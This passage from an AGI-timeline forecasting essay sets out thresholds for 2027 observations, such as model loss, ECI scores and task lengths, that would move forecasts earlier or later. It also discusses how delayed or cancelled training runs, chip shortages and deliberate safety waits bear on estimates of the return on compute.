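| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI in 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | The medians don't reveal anyone's reasons |

Disagreement about the return on compute can't explain most of the gap between these dates. In the base example, even a return of zero puts AGI in 2039. A date of 2050 would require either that AGI is still about 28 orders of magnitude away or that total progress is only 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, which is less than a doubling. People who give such dates probably believe that AGI needs much more effective compute, that growth will slow, or that increasing effective compute won't be enough, and convincing them that GPT-4.5 paid off wouldn't resolve any of these doubts.

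### What to look for in 2027

The thresholds below are calculated from figures given earlier, and no forecaster has adopted them. Results between the two columns should move the date very little.

| Observation | Points to an earlier date | Points to a later date | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI gap between two models with the same post-training, one pretrained with five times the compute | 7 points or more | Under 3.5 points | Return on compute |
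| Loss of the base model that Anthropic plans to start training in January | 0.207 or lower | 0.222 or higher | Return on compute |
| OpenAI's best loss on its own code by 1 July | Below 0.70 | Above 0.715 | Pace of pretraining from all causes |
| Best ECI score by September | 190 or more | 175 or less | Overall pace |
| Length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time, by November | 2 hours or more | Under 30 minutes | Whether benchmark gains carry over to work |
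| Anthropic's pace compared with its rate before October 2025, if METR measures it again | Above 2.5 times | Below 1.3 times | AI-assisted research |

Comparing models with equal post-training would be the most useful. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with at most about ten times the pretraining compute. At that rate, a fivefold increase should add 7 points.

The thresholds for Anthropic's loss use Nesov's guess of 1.5e27 FLOP for the postponed run. In his comments on backslashN's post, he also suspects that Anthropic's best internal model, which has a loss of 0.225, reflects better methods more than greater size. If that model used 3e26 FLOP, the postponed run would use five times as much and should remove 22% to 25% of the reducible loss. That would lower the loss to about 0.218 if the floor is 0.195, or about 0.208 if the floor is 0.155. With either floor, a loss of 0.222 or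 higher would mean less than half the expected improvement. This test requires Anthropic to publish both the run's compute and its loss.

OpenAI's loss should give an earlier signal. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, it would fall below 0.70 by about February 2027 on METR's steep trend of 0.156 a year. At the pre-2026 rate, it would still be about 0.72 in July 2027. A fall below 0.70 would also test Pachocki's forecast of new abilities, if forecasters name the abilities beforehand.

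The ECI is too imprecise to detect a halved return on compute within a year. At 15 points a year, the best score would rise from 167 to 182 by September 2027. In the base example, halving the return would reduce the rise to about 10.5 points, for a score between 177 and 178. That difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be measurement error, since Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a score of 154 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The threshold of 175 corresponds to growth that has slowed to its pace before 2024, and the threshold of 190 to growth 50% faster than today's.

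The threshold for real tasks starts from Naam's figure of about 16 minutes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If that length doubled every four months, as recent benchmark horizons have, it would pass 2 hours in a year on the same set of tasks.

A model from the January run probably won't reach customers before the summer, so forecasters will have to wait until 2028 for a full year of sales to judge whether the run was worth its cost.

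### Delayed and cancelled runs

A company might postpone a run because it expects poor results, but Anthropic's stated reasons for waiting until January were security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. But Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and a false statement there would expose it to legal risk.

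Under Bayes' rule, the delay matters only if it is more likely with one return on compute than with the other. A company that expected a weak model would lose less by waiting, but it would also have less reason to worry about theft. These two effects roughly cancel, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate of r should stay the same.

The delay can still move the date slightly. If compute contributes nothing for six weeks while work on algorithms continues, the base example loses 0.08 orders of magnitude, or about 25 days. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, and it wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Longer waits would mainly slow AI-assisted research. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so deliberate delays could make AGI arrive later than those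 dates without showing that their forecasting model was wrong.

A chip shortage slows the growth of compute, c, but doesn't change the return on compute, r. If growth falls from fivefold to threefold a year, the wait in the base example rises from 5.1 to 6.3 years. A forecaster who also lowers r because the large run never happened counts the same shortage twice. Forecasters could easily make this mistake about the 1e27 FLOP run that OpenAI lacked the spare chips for in 2025.

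A cancelled release is just as ambiguous, since the company may be using the large model to train cheaper ones. Understanding AI noted in December 2024 that Google had not released a new large model for a year, while its smaller models kept exceeding expectations. It would be more telling if a company had enough chips available and no security reason to wait, but kept its base models the same size through two generations of hardware and spent the extra compute elsewhere.
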